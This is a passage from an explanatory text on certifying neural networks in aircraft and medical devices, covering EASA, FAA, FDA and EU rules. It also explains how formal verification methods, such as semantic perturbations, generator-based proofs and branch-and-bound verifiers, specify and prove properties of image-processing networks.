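The proposed rule is a separate document, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. The Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025) dates it to 10 November 2025 and lists its contents as detailed specifications, acceptable means of compliance and guidance material. According to Unmanned Airspace, it covers Levels 1 and 2, and a second proposal will apply its general framework to individual branches of aviation. In September 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) still described the agency as moving towards those domain-specific requirements. NPA 2025-07 is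 therefore a draft, and a company cannot yet obtain approval by complying with it.

EASA also presents the proposal as a response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Article 108 of the Act amends the EU's basic aviation law so that future aviation rules must take those requirements into account. Aircraft makers will meet them through EASA's rules, without a second approval under the Act.

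Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* describes the proposed requirements as independent of any particular technology, which makes a compulsory proof unlikely. EASA's recent paper on its own approach supports this, since the evidence it lists under AI assurance includes verification, validation and robustness testing but does not mention proof separately. The paper also suggests that authorities ask how an applicant has verified the model's robustness and its performance on new data. A proof could form part of the answer on robustness. The paper adds that the effort should be in proportion to the risk and to how heavily people rely on the system, which could one day justify requiring proofs for the most critical functions.

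### What ForMuLA found

EASA examined formal proof most directly in ForMuLA, a project with the avionics company Collins Aerospace that reported in April 2023. According to EASA's summary of the findings, formal methods can help assess a network's stability, robustness and compliance with intended behaviour. These properties correspond to important certification objectives in the agency's concept paper. The report recommends no specific tool and has no regulatory force.

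The project tried the methods on a network that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment, so that ground staff can decide when to replace them. Properties of such a network are fairly easy to write. A stability requirement might be that if measurement noise changes each reading by at most 1%, the estimate changes by no more than ten hours. A requirement on intended behaviour might be that a sign of increasing wear never lengthens the predicted life if everything else is unchanged. This second requirement resembles the braking-distance assumption in the previous chapter.

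The demonstration combined formal and statistical methods and covered both data quality and the network's behaviour. It supports the idea that proofs can fit into a certification process. The support is weaker for runway detection, because the bearing network is used for maintenance on the ground, where staff have time to question an odd estimate, and its inputs avoid the difficulty of defining a runway in pixels. EASA lists scalability as an unsolved problem and calls for research on networks with many inputs.

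Another research project, MLEAP, began in May 2022 and was to use ForMuLA's results in one of its tasks. It aimed to find concrete ways of meeting the learning-assurance objectives. EASA managed the project for the European Commission, with Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the verification company Numalis as partners. In the United States, a 2024 study for NASA also includes formal specification and checking of properties among the kinds of evidence a developer might offer.

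### The industry standard and the FAA

A company also needs a detailed standard to follow, comparable to DO-178C. SAE International and EUROCAE have been writing one since 2019, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. An SAE ballot on the draft closed in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments. In August 2025 the committee planned to publish the standard in June 2026. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives a later target, the third quarter of 2026, and EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group's page, still lists a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. The committee wants authorities to recognise the standard as a means of compliance, and EASA's proposal already refers to the draft.

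According to SAE International and EUROCAE, the first issue will cover only supervised learning that stops before the system enters service, and only for functions at Level C or below. The committee presents the limit as a safeguard against the uncertainties of a new technology. The draft therefore offers no route to approval for functions at Levels A and B, where an undetected error could kill people, even with stronger evidence such as a proof.

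At the low end of the scale, researchers have already tried to design a complete process. Sridhar and colleagues took a network that identifies military and civilian vehicles from the air through a proposed Level D certification. Reviewers and automated checks score each activity, and the scores for development, verification, quality assurance and configuration management combine into a weighted total:

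$$S = \sum_{j=1}^{4} w_j S_j.$$

A total score of at least 80 but below 90 out of 100 counts as "strong assurance", and 90 or more as "optimal assurance". The exercise uncovered weaknesses, including missing records of light and weather in the dataset and worse performance on noisy images. But because the total is a weighted sum, good paperwork can compensate for bad behaviour. With equal weights, scores of 95 for three of the processes and 60 for verification give a total of 86, which still counts as "strong assurance". With a specification, a single counterexample is enough to show that the system doesn't meet it.

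The FAA is at an earlier stage than EASA. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) sets out principles and plans but no certification requirements. It distinguishes systems that stop learning before use from those that keep learning in service, and favours starting with low-risk applications and building on industry standards. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* describes both agencies as still developing guidance.

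### What the FDA asks of medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved medical products with learned components for years, so it already has an established process for them. Most image-analysis software takes the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market, which in practice means that it has the same intended use and is comparably safe and effective.

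Some of the requirements are binding. The FDA's quality-system regulation, which has incorporated the international standard ISO 13485 since February 2026, requires manufacturers to verify and validate their designs. "Verify" here means to confirm with objective evidence, usually tests, that the design meets its requirements, which is broader than formal verification. Manufacturers also commonly follow IEC 62304, a medical software standard that requires more work when the possible injury is more severe, much as DO-178C does for aircraft software. The most serious category is Class C in IEC 62304 but Level A in DO-178C.

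Software that points out suspected abnormalities to a radiologist must also satisfy 21 CFR 892.2070. The manufacturer must show that radiologists perform better with the software than without it. The test data must contain enough cases from important subgroups, including those that differ in how the scanner acquired the image, to estimate performance for each with a confidence interval. These subgroup estimates help catch dataset bias, because an average over all patients can hide a failure on one type of scanner, but they can reveal only differences between recorded groups.

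The FDA's guidance is more detailed but not binding. In January 2025 the agency issued a draft, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, on what to include in an application and how to manage a product throughout its life. Under the draft, manufacturers should explain where their data came from, how they established the correct answers, how they kept test data separate from training data, and how well both represent the intended patients. They should also report results by subgroup and, where appropriate, plan to monitor performance after release. The draft does not include formal proof among its recommendations.

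In December 2024, the FDA finalised a second guidance document, which covers updates. Manufacturers normally need a new authorisation for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, which discourages retraining. Congress therefore allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan, which describes the intended changes, the method for developing and testing them, and their benefits and risks. If a retrained network passes the tests in the plan, the manufacturer can release it without another application.

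Formal proof would fit well into such a plan, although the guidance does not suggest it. A manufacturer could commit to proving a named property again after each round of training. For example, it could prove that a scanner's marker never changes the result for any scan in a stated set.

### European device law and the AI Act

In the EU, the Medical Device Regulation of 2017 is binding and applies to software as well as hardware. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment falls into Class IIa or higher, depending on how much harm a wrong decision could cause. An independent organisation called a notified body must assess products in these classes before they go on sale. The manufacturer must show that the software performs reliably and repeatably for its intended use, that development followed the state of the art, and that any remaining risks are acceptable given the benefits to patients.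 It must also evaluate clinical evidence and continue to collect data once the product is in use. The regulation does not require any particular verification method.

The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, adds duties specific to learned components. AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, counts as high-risk if a notified body must assess the device. Article 10 requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Developers must also look for biases that could affect health and safety, and account for the setting where the system will be used. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, including resilience to errors and to inputs manipulated to cause mistakes. The Act gives no numerical threshold for "appropriate" and does not require proof.

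These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. They were due to start in August 2027, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed them. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (*The National Law Review*, July 2026), high-risk duties now begin on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In December 2025 the European Commission also proposed a reform of device law that would treat medical devices more like aircraft under the Act, by applying the AI requirements through the sector's own rules.

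### A standard for proving robustness

ISO/IEC 24029-2:2023 is the most direct standard on the subject. According to its title, it provides a methodology for using formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. This published international standard is voluntary and covers neural networks in general rather than those used in aircraft or medicine specifically.

It distinguishes several kinds of property. Stability concerns whether the output stays the same while the input varies within a stated range. An ISO/IEC draft of the next part of the series defines it as the ability to produce "invariant output under specified perturbations on input", which makes local robustness a special case of stability. Sensitivity concerns how much the output changes, so it suits outputs such as a runway's coordinates better than yes-or-no answers. Relevance concerns which parts of the input affect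 the result. Reachability concerns what can happen when a network acts repeatedly in an environment, as a collision-avoidance system does.

A developer can use the standard to state and check such a property in a way others can follow, but it sets no minimum range of inputs. A lesion network that is provably stable when every pixel changes by one brightness level out of 256 could satisfy the method and still fail whenever a technician adjusts the contrast. An authority relying on the standard would have to specify the perturbations and their sizes for each use.

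| Document | Status in late 2026 | Formal proof |
|---|---|---|
| DO-178C with DO-333 | Accepted means of compliance | One accepted method, for hand-written software |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 2 | Non-binding guidance | One possible way to meet some objectives |
| NPA 2025-07 | Draft | Not mandatory |
| ForMuLA | Study | Recommended for further development |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Draft | Not mandatory |
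| FAA roadmap | Plan without requirements | Not mandatory |
| FDA regulations | Binding | Absent |
| FDA guidance on AI devices | Non-binding; change plans final, lifecycle guidance issued as a draft in 2025 | Absent |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Binding | Absent |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Law, applying to devices from August 2028 | Absent |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Published, voluntary | The method it describes |

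### A runway detector seeks approval

Suppose a company wants its detector to guide an automatic landing in poor visibility. An unnoticed position error could cause a crash, so it counts as a catastrophic failure in the safety assessment. If the whole function depended on the detector, the detector would need Level A, and the new industry standard would not apply even after publication.

The company could restrict the detector to clear weather and have it only confirm what the pilot sees, which might lower the rating to major or minor. It could also add an independent safeguard. ARP4754, aviation's standard for developing whole systems, allows one of two independent parts to have a lower assurance level if the other meets the highest, so a Level C detector might work alongside a Level A monitor. Or the company could negotiate special conditions, which EASA writes for individual designs with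 features that existing rules do not cover. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* mentions work on special conditions for large aeroplanes and a traffic-detection system that EASA thought it might certify early in 2026, though this does not establish that approval followed.

Whichever option it chooses, the company has to supply an error rate for the detector, which DO-178C never required for software. The safety assessment needs this rate because a learned detector is expected to be wrong sometimes. In the easier case, where the worst outcome is major, the limit is $10^{-5}$ per flight hour, or $2 \times 10^{-5}$ per landing if flights last two hours and end in one landing. By the rule of three in the previous chapter, showing this from trials alone would take about 150,000 independent approaches without a failure.

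The company would therefore combine a smaller set of flights with simulated images, evidence from the W-shaped process and checks elsewhere in the system. It could also prove that, for selected images, the predicted corners barely move under any brightness change within a stated range. EASA could accept that proof as evidence of robustness, but the proof would not reduce the 150,000 approaches by any agreed amount, because no standard yet sets how many trials a proof can replace.

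### A lesion segmenter seeks approval

Suppose a manufacturer has a network that outlines brain lesions on MRI scans after a radiologist has found them, so that doctors can measure any growth. In the United States, the manufacturer would probably apply through the 510(k) route and compare its product with an existing measuring tool. It would not be asked for a failure rate per hour. It might instead test the network on 300 scans against outlines by several radiologists, and report the average Dice score, volume errors and results for each subgroup.

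Medical regulators can accept error rates that would be unacceptable in a landing system, because the alternative is often a person who also makes mistakes. For example, the manufacturer might later want the software to find lesions as well. If radiologists find 850 of 1,000 lesions alone and 900 with the software, the combined system still misses one in ten. It may deserve approval anyway, as long as the extra false alarms do not cause more harm than finding the additional 50 lesions prevents. That comparison depends on patients' outcomes and on how doctors respond to the software, and does not involve a proof.

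Subgroup results can look more reassuring than they are. If only 15 of the 300 scans came from one make of scanner and the network failed on none of them, its failure rate on that scanner could still be as high as 18% at 95% confidence. The most direct remedy would be to collect more scans from that make. The manufacturer could also prove that the outlines barely change under one physical difference between scanners, such as contrast. The proof would cover every value of that difference within a set range, but only for the scans the manufacturer chose, and it would not cover other differences between scanners.

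To sell the device in the EU, the manufacturer would submit its clinical evaluation and technical documents to a notified body. From August 2028, the manufacturer would also have to show that it meets the AI Act's requirements on data and robustness, unless the proposed reform changes how they apply. A proof that followed ISO/IEC 24029-2 could support its robustness claim. The notified body would still have to decide whether the manufacturer had proved the right property, and neither the Act nor device law sets out how to do this.

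## How can a requirement be written for an image?

Since nobody can define the set of all images that show a runway or a tumour, researchers write requirements for smaller sets that they can describe, such as every version of one photograph within a range of brightness, or every picture a simulator can draw. Girard-Satabin and colleagues, whose example is a self-driving car that must avoid pedestrians, point out that without such a set the formula gets no further than

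$$\text{for every } x \in\ ?,\quad \Phi_?(f(x)).$$

The first question mark stands for the missing set of images, and the second for the missing condition on the output, which depends on where the pedestrians are in $x$. Researchers have defined the set and the condition in several ways. Requirements that cover more images generally rely on more assumptions about how images are formed.

### Variations on one photograph

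Local robustness uses a single labelled example $x_0$ to define both the set of images and the required output. The output must stay the same for every image within a distance $\varepsilon$ of $x_0$. This assumes only that the label is right and that no change of size $\varepsilon$ could make it wrong. But the requirement lets every pixel change independently, which resembles the grain of a camera sensor more than the change in lighting when a cloud passes in front of the sun.

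A semantic perturbation is a change with a physical meaning that a few parameters can describe. For contrast and brightness, the formula is

$$x' = a\,x_0 + b,$$

where $a$ adjusts the contrast, $b$ adjusts the brightness, and both are the same for every pixel. Suppose pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), $a$ lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and $b$ lies between −0.05 and 0.05. A white pixel can then darken by up to 0.15, or about 38 brightness levels out of 255, far more than the two levels typical of local robustness. Yet the whole set has only two parameters. Independent noise on an image with 150,528 colour values has 150,528.

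The difference matters even for two pixels. Suppose a simple edge detector subtracts the right pixel from the left and reports an edge if the result is positive. With values of 0.6 and 0.4, the result is 0.2. Under the formula above, $b$ cancels out and the result is $0.2a$, which is never below 0.18, so the detector always finds the edge. The formula changes the left pixel by at most 0.11. If each pixel could instead change by that much independently, the left could fall to 0.49 and the right could rise to 0.51, and the edge would disappear. A verifier that could model only independent noise could not prove that this detector withstands a change of brightness.

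Engineers can give the formula to a verifier by adding one layer to the front of the network. Because the photograph $x_0$ is fixed, $a\,x_0 + b$ is linear in $a$ and $b$, so the photograph's pixel values become the weights on $a$, and the verifier receives a network whose only inputs are $a$ and $b$. Cameras cannot record values below 0 or above 1. Two ReLUs can reproduce this limit, since $\mathrm{ReLU}(t) - \mathrm{ReLU}(t-1)$ equals $t$ between 0 and 1, 0 below that range and 1 above it. Blur can be encoded in much the same way if it is modelled as a mix of the photograph and a blurred copy. Camera motion is harder to encode because pixel values change nonlinearly as the camera turns, and the verifier has to bound those changes.

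The requirement still depends on $x_0$, so somebody has to take and label each photograph. No values of $a$ and $b$ can reproduce the effect of raindrops on the lens.

### Putting a simulator inside the proof

CAMUS, the framework that Girard-Satabin and colleagues propose, does without photographs. A simulator $g$ takes a list of scene settings $s$, such as the weather and the position of each pedestrian, and returns an image $g(s)$. The requirement is then

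$$\text{for every } s \in S,\quad \Phi(s, f(g(s))).$$

This defines both the set of images, which is everything the simulator can draw, and the right answer for each image, which is part of $s$. For a runway detector, $s$ would contain the positions of the aircraft and the runway, and $\Phi$ could require each predicted corner to be within five pixels of where those positions put it. This approach makes a much larger assumption, that the simulator's images are realistic and varied enough to stand in for real ones.

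Girard-Satabin and colleagues also suggest splitting the network into a perception part $p$, which recovers the settings from the image, and a reasoning part, which decides what to do. The requirement for perception is

$$\text{for every } s \in S,\quad \|s - p(g(s))\| \le \varepsilon,$$

and it can leave out irrelevant settings such as decoration. A manufacturer could prove this once, and repeat only the proof about reasoning for a country with different traffic rules. The second proof should be easier, because the reasoning part works with a short list of settings instead of an image.

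The experiment tests the idea only on tiny black and white images, measuring 3 by 3, 5 by 5 or 7 by 7 pixels. Each obstacle is one white pixel, and the network must signal "change direction" if there is an obstacle in the bottom half. The general-purpose solver z3 proved that the network never misses such an obstacle, taking 0.04 seconds for the smallest images, 30 seconds for the middle size and 434 seconds for the largest. Of three other solvers, one proved this for the two smaller sizes and two proved nothing within an hour.

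The proof covers far more 7-by-7 images than the 500 used to train the network, whichever way the possible images are counted. The paper counts 19,650, which is exactly the number with three or fewer white pixels, so the script that drew them probably placed at most three obstacles. But the solver's constraint, as the paper describes it, was only that each pixel is 0 or 1, which allows $2^{49}$ images, or about 560 trillion.

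However, the experiment did not address the hard part, which is encoding a simulator in the formula. The images were so simple that the formula needed no simulator, and the researchers left that problem for later. A realistic driving simulator may have thousands or millions of settings, and its code would have to become part of the formula. The function in this experiment, by contrast, is one a programmer could write by hand in a line or two. The project's page, LRI's *Formal proofs of neural networks trained with simulators*, lists larger images as in progress.

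### A camera built from ReLUs

The geometry of a runway is simple enough to put into a proof. Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022), in *NNLander-VeriF*, describe the runway as two parallel lines, 3,000 metres long and 40 metres apart, and use a pinhole model of the camera. In that model, a point $X$ metres to the side and $Z$ metres ahead appears in the image at the horizontal position

$$u = c\,\frac{X}{Z} + u_0,$$

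where $c$ depends on the lens and sensor, and $u_0$ is the middle of the image. A point twice as far ahead appears half as far from the middle. The division by $Z$ causes trouble, because a ReLU network can only compute functions made of straight pieces and cannot reproduce this curve exactly.

Santa Cruz and Shoukry avoid the division by describing the aircraft's state with the pixel coordinates of the two ends of a runway line, plus one number calculated from these, instead of altitude, distance and pitch. Finding the pixels that the line passes through then requires only sums and comparisons of signs. A pixel is white if the line crosses one of its four edges, and two segments cross if the ends of each lie on opposite sides of the other. Two numbers $a$ and $b$ have the same sign exactly when $|a+b| = |a| + |b|$, and two ReLUs can compute an absolute value, as in the toy network of the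 first chapter, so the whole test fits into a network. For each line, it takes 68 ReLUs per pixel, or 17,408 for a 16 by 16 image. The network needs no training because the geometry determines every weight.

The researchers connected this camera network to a trained landing controller with two layers of 128 nodes, so that the combined network maps the aircraft's state to a pitch command. They divided the possible states into $16^3 = 4{,}096$ regions and calculated how far the command could differ from its value at the centre of a region before the aircraft's motion might become unsafe. A verifier then checked that the command stays within this margin, and the researchers report that the controller is safe. The check took 76 seconds per region on average, a rate at which all 4,096 regions would take about three and a half days. The timings in the paper are for 100 random regions and for regions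 1 to 500.

The requirement was only that the aircraft avoid one unsafe combination of distance, altitude and pitch, and the analysis looked 20 steps ahead, which is two seconds of flight. The paper also states two properties a landing should have, that the aircraft eventually reaches the ground with its nose level and that it always does so before the runway ends, but reports no proof of either. The model assumes constant speed, a heading straight towards the runway, and a noise-free camera that sees only the runway lines. Still, no other method here gives an exact link between the aircraft's position and the image, and its omissions are easy to identify.

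### Images from a learned generator

Real runways have skid marks and worn paint, which have no convenient formula. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) trained a conditional generative adversarial network (GAN) to draw them. (The lead author is Sydney Katz; Guy Katz led the early ACAS Xu proofs.) A GAN consists of two networks that train against each other. Here, the generator draws an image for a given aircraft position, and the discriminator is trained to distinguish it from images in the dataset. The generator also receives two random numbers, called latent variables, which account for other variation between images, such as how much of a centreline dash is in view.

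The training data were 10,000 images from a flight simulator, all from one 200-metre stretch of runway, with the aircraft up to 11 metres off the centreline and up to 30 degrees off the right heading. The researchers then joined a small version of the generator to the taxiing controller. The combined system has only four inputs: sideways position, heading and the two latent variables. The requirement covers every combination of them within a stated range.

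To check it, the team divided the positions and headings into 16,384 cells, used a verifier to bound the steering command in each, and worked out which cells the aircraft could reach next. They proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from any starting position on it, as long as the initial heading error is reasonably small. In most of the cells they could not prove safe, the aircraft is near the edge and pointing outwards, so it probably has no time to turn. From anywhere on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees, the aircraft settles near the centreline within 16 seconds.

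The latent variables are the weak point, because nobody can translate a latent value such as 0.9 into a condition on a real runway. The variables ranged from −1 to 1 in training, but Katz and colleagues found that the generator often drew faulty images near the limits, so they verified only the range from −0.8 to 0.8. This removes 36% of the possible combinations. Nobody can tell which runway conditions were removed, though the cut seems sensible because the faulty images do not show realistic runways and the generator still matched the training images about as well.

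*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* tries to fix this with a world model, a network that learns to generate the observations of an environment. It gives each latent variable a physical meaning, such as a level of lighting, so a proof over a range of these variables covers a stated range of conditions. An earlier world model for verification, which Geng and colleagues published in 2025, generates exactly one image for each state, so it includes no variation between images of the same state. In the newer work, the latent variables can take any value in their range at every step, so the proof also covers lighting that flickers from frame to frame.

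The new model's images are also closer to the originals. Their structural similarity score, which is 1 for identical images, was 0.904 for taxiing, compared with 0.849 for a GAN of the same size. For colour images of a car braking in front of an obstacle, the scores were 0.823 and 0.489. The older braking GANs roughly matched the average brightness but did not preserve the structure of the scene.

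The most complete proof uses the least realistic images. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* divided the braking problem into 10,000 combinations of distance and speed. It proved 2,669 safe, found failures in 3,463 and left 3,868 undecided. The 2026 work settled all 10,000, with 6,536 proved safe and 3,464 failures, but it used the older greyscale GAN, whose structural similarity is only 0.449. With the more faithful colour model, it proved 4,677 safe, found failures in 3,498 and left 1,825 undecided, nearly all because the researchers had not yet analysed them. For the colour run, they also replaced the controller's image-reading part with one that is easier to verify.

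### Requirements for the whole system

The taxiing and braking studies do not require the network to estimate every position correctly. They require the aircraft to stay on the runway and the car to stop in time. If $p_t$ is the aircraft's distance from the centreline in metres at step $t$, the taxiing requirement is

$$|p_t| \le 10\quad \text{for every step } t,$$

from every starting state in the set and under every sequence of latent values. This fills the second blank without a right answer for any single image.

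It also tolerates harmless errors. Suppose the network always places the aircraft one metre too far to the right but estimates the heading correctly. The controller steers until the estimated offset is zero, so the aircraft settles one metre to the left of the centreline and stays on the runway. A requirement that every estimate be accurate to half a metre would reject this network. However, the proof depends on a model of how the aircraft moves. Katz and colleagues assume a constant speed of 5 metres per second and no wind or skidding.

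VerifAI, the toolkit that Dreossi and colleagues used to make a simulated car crash near traffic cones, also starts from a requirement on the whole system. Such a requirement can double as a score. If the car must stay at least $d_{\min}$ from the cones and its distance at step $t$ is $d_t$, then

$$\rho = \min_t d_t - d_{\min}$$

is negative exactly when the car breaks the rule, and a search can concentrate on scenes where $\rho$ is low. VerifAI only has to run the simulator, so the simulator can be as detailed as anyone likes. No one has to turn it into a formula or replace it with a network. But a search cannot prove that there are no failures, so for now developers have to choose between a realistic simulator without a proof and a proof about a much simpler one.

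### Does a proof about generated images apply to real ones?

A proof over generated images covers only what the generator can produce. If the generator never produces a wet runway, a network that fails on wet runways can still pass verification. *Scalable Surrogate Verification* acknowledges that safety with a GAN does not guarantee safety in the real world, and presents its method as a step beyond simulation and testing.

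Katz and colleagues tried to measure the gap between the training images and generated ones. For each training image, they used a verifier to find the closest image their generator could produce, then reported the share of training images within a given distance of their closest match. This exposed a fault in an alternative generator, which had mostly learned to produce images of the gaps between the centreline dashes. For the generator they used, the worst match differed slightly in the angle of the edge line. They also ran the controller on both kinds of image from nine starting positions, and the aircraft followed similar paths.

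These are measurements on a sample, and they do not bound the gap. A bound would need two parts. First, for every real image $x$ taken in state $s$, the generator would have to produce one within some distance $r$. Second, the network would have to meet its requirement even when noise of size $r$ is added to a generated image:

$$\text{for every } s, z \text{ and every } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\| \le r,\quad \Phi(s, f(g(s,z) + \delta)).$$

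Here $z$ stands for the latent variables. Together, the two parts would extend the proof to every real image. A verifier could attempt the second part, and Katz and colleagues list combining generated images with noise as future work. This may be difficult, because $r$ must be large enough to reach the real images. On their 128-pixel images, a distance of 1 spread evenly changes every pixel by about 23 brightness levels.

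The first part can only be statistical. If 10,000 new, independent images all lay within $r$ of a generated one, the share of images further away would be at most about 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. This guarantee covers images from the same source, and images used to train the generator would not count toward the 10,000. *Stochastic World Models* measures similarity on held-out frames and states that no formal guarantee connects its model to the camera it replaces. The "real" frames in the taxiing and braking studies also come from simulators, which leaves a second gap between simulated and real images.

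A geometric model also differs from a real camera. The camera network in NNLander-VeriF is meant to reproduce the pinhole formula exactly, but no real camera follows that formula exactly, and the model includes no noise. However, an engineer can list what the model leaves out, which is not possible for a GAN.

A counterexample found with a generator is easier to trust than a proof, because an engineer can recreate the scene in a better simulator, or on a runway, and see whether the network fails there too. No single scene can confirm a proof in this way. Generators therefore seem more useful at present for finding faults than for certifying that there are none.

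### What could this mean for a medical scan?

The physics of a scanner is about as well understood as that of a camera, so it is possible to calculate roughly what a CT scanner will record for a given arrangement of tissue. But there is no rule for which arrangements count as a tumour. No short list of numbers defines a lesion the way four corners define a runway, and two patients with similar scans may have different diagnoses.

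Requirements about how the scanner made the image therefore carry over best. MRI brightness has no fixed unit, so the same tissue can look brighter on one machine than on another. The formula $x' = a\,x_0 + b$ describes a simple version of this difference, and the contrast proof suggested in the previous chapter for a lesion segmenter could use it. Other formulas can describe a bias field.

A simulator would have to define the disease. Suppose an engineer takes a healthy scan $h$ and adds a ball of brightness $c$ at a chosen place:

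$$x = h + c\,m,$$

where $m$ is 1 inside the ball and 0 outside. The right outline is now known exactly, and the requirement could be that the network marks at least 90% of the ball for every $c$ between 0.2 and 0.5. Since $x$ is linear in $c$, this is no harder to write for a verifier than a change of brightness, although it needs a separate proof for each size and position. But real tumours have irregular edges and push other tissue aside. A network that passes has shown that it finds bright balls, and one that fails may even be right to ignore something that looks so artificial.

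A learned generator could draw more convincing tumours, but it could also build the dataset's mistakes into the requirement. The taxiing generator receives the aircraft's exact position from the flight simulator, whereas a generator for scans would receive a person's diagnosis, which may be wrong. If the radiologists who labelled the data often missed small tumours, the generator would learn to draw some small tumours under the label "healthy", and the network would have to overlook them to meet the requirement.

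A requirement on the whole system runs into a different obstacle, because there is no equation for how a doctor responds to an outline or how a patient responds to treatment. Smaller systems are more promising. Software that measures a lesion's growth compares two scans of the same patient, and it should not report growth when only the scanner settings have changed. If $V$ is the volume that the network outlines, an engineer could require

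$$|V(a_1 x + b_1) - V(a_2 x + b_2)| \le 0.05\,V(a_1 x + b_1)$$

for all contrast and brightness settings within a stated range. This formula uses the network twice. According to Ladner and colleagues, the verification competition's standard format for specifications, VNN-LIB, could not express such properties until version 2.0 came out in 2026. A proof would rule out false growth from those settings on the scans the engineer chose.

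## How does a verifier prove a property of a network?

A verifier calculates limits that the output cannot exceed for any input in the stated set. If the limits are tight enough, they prove the property. If they are too loose, most verifiers split the problem into smaller cases and calculate new limits for each one. A network with two inputs and two hidden nodes is enough to show how this works:

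$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2),\quad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2),\quad y = h_1 + h_2.$$

Both inputs lie between −1 and 1, and the specification is that $y$ stays below 2.5. The specification holds because the maximum value of $y$ is 2, at $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 0$.

Many tools first look for a counterexample, because finding one disproves the property. A common search starts at a random input and repeatedly makes the small change that raises $y$ fastest. If a step leaves the set of allowed inputs, the search moves to the nearest allowed input. In this example, it stops at $y = 2$. This doesn't prove the property, because the search can miss higher values of $y$ elsewhere in the set.

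### Interval bounds

The simplest proof method, used on the toy network in the first chapter, computes a lower and an upper bound for each value in the network, layer by layer. Both sums, $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$, lie between −2 and 2. After the ReLU, $h_1$ and $h_2$ each lie between 0 and 2, so $y$ lies between 0 and 4. The calculation takes little more time than running the network twice. The method is sound, but an upper bound of 4 cannot prove that $y$ stays below 2.5.

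For $y$ to reach 4, both sums would have to equal 2. The first sum equals 2 only if $x_2 = 1$, and the second only if $x_2 = -1$. Intervals do not record that both sums contain the same $x_2$, so they allow this impossible combination. In a deep network, the error can grow with every layer.

### Replacing the ReLU with straight lines

A better method keeps each bound as a formula in the inputs. Linear formulas are easy to add and multiply by weights, but the ReLU has a kink at zero. Let $z$ be the sum entering a ReLU, with a lowest value $l$ below zero and a highest value $u$ above it. The straight line between the two ends of the ReLU's graph never falls below the graph:

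$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) \le \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}.$$

With $l = -2$ and $u = 2$, this becomes $h \le (z+2)/2$. Adding the bounds for the two nodes gives

$$y \le \frac{x_1 + x_2 + 2}{2} + \frac{x_1 - x_2 + 2}{2} = x_1 + 2 \le 3.$$

The two $x_2$ terms cancel, which removes the impossible combination and lowers the limit from 4 to 3. The limit is still above 2 because the line lies above the ReLU. At $z = 0$, for instance, the line gives 1 and the ReLU gives 0.

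If a later layer subtracts a node, the verifier needs a lower bound for it as well. Any line $h \ge \alpha z$ with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 will do, but some choices are better than others. Suppose the output were $h_1 - h_2$ instead. Then

$$h_1 - h_2 \le \frac{x_1 + x_2 + 2}{2} - \alpha\,(x_1 - x_2).$$

The right-hand side can reach 3 with $\alpha = 1$, but with $\alpha = 0$ it cannot exceed 2, the true maximum. The α in α,β-CROWN stands for these slopes. The program adjusts them step by step to tighten the bounds, using matrix arithmetic that runs fast on graphics processors.

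### Branch and bound

A limit of 3 is still too high, so the verifier picks a ReLU whose sum can be positive or negative and analyzes the two cases separately. The ReLU is exactly linear in each case, because it passes on a positive sum unchanged and returns zero for a negative one.

1. If $x_1 + x_2 \le 0$, then $h_1 = 0$. Since $h_2$ is at most 2, so is $y$, and this case needs no further work.
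2. If $x_1 + x_2 \ge 0$, then $h_1 = x_1 + x_2$. With the straight-line bound for $h_2$, $y$ is at most $1.5x_1 + 0.5x_2 + 1$, which can still reach 3. The verifier therefore also splits on the sign of $x_1 - x_2$:
   - If $x_1 - x_2 \ge 0$, then $y = (x_1 + x_2) + (x_1 - x_2) = 2x_1$, which is at most 2.
   - If $x_1 - x_2 \le 0$, then $y = x_1 + x_2$, which is also at most 2.

The property holds because $y$ is at most 2 in every case. When both sums are positive, the verifier has to add their formulas before looking for the maximum, because adding their ranges would give 4 again.

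Two ReLUs have four combinations of signs, but the proof needed only three cases because the first case required no further split. If the bounds settle a case after three splits, the verifier can skip every combination of the remaining ReLUs within it, which in a large network can cut the running time from centuries to seconds. The β in α,β-CROWN stands for multipliers that add the condition defining each case, such as $x_1 + x_2 \ge 0$, to the calculation of the bounds. Without them, the bounds would also have to hold for inputs outside that case.

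A verifier can also split the input ranges, for example by treating positive and negative $x_1$ separately. This works well for ACAS Xu, which has five inputs, but for an image with 150,528 colour values, halving every range once would produce $2^{150{,}528}$ cases.

Results from the 2026 competition give a rough idea of how much branching adds. Ladner and colleagues include a deliberately basic tool, SuperSimple, which searches for counterexamples and calculates straight-line bounds but never splits. Each instance in the competition is one network with one specification and a time limit. SuperSimple solved 1,551 of the 3,373 instances in the main track, while α,β-CROWN solved 3,164. On ACAS Xu, SuperSimple proved only 54 of the 139 properties that the best tools proved.

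### Star sets

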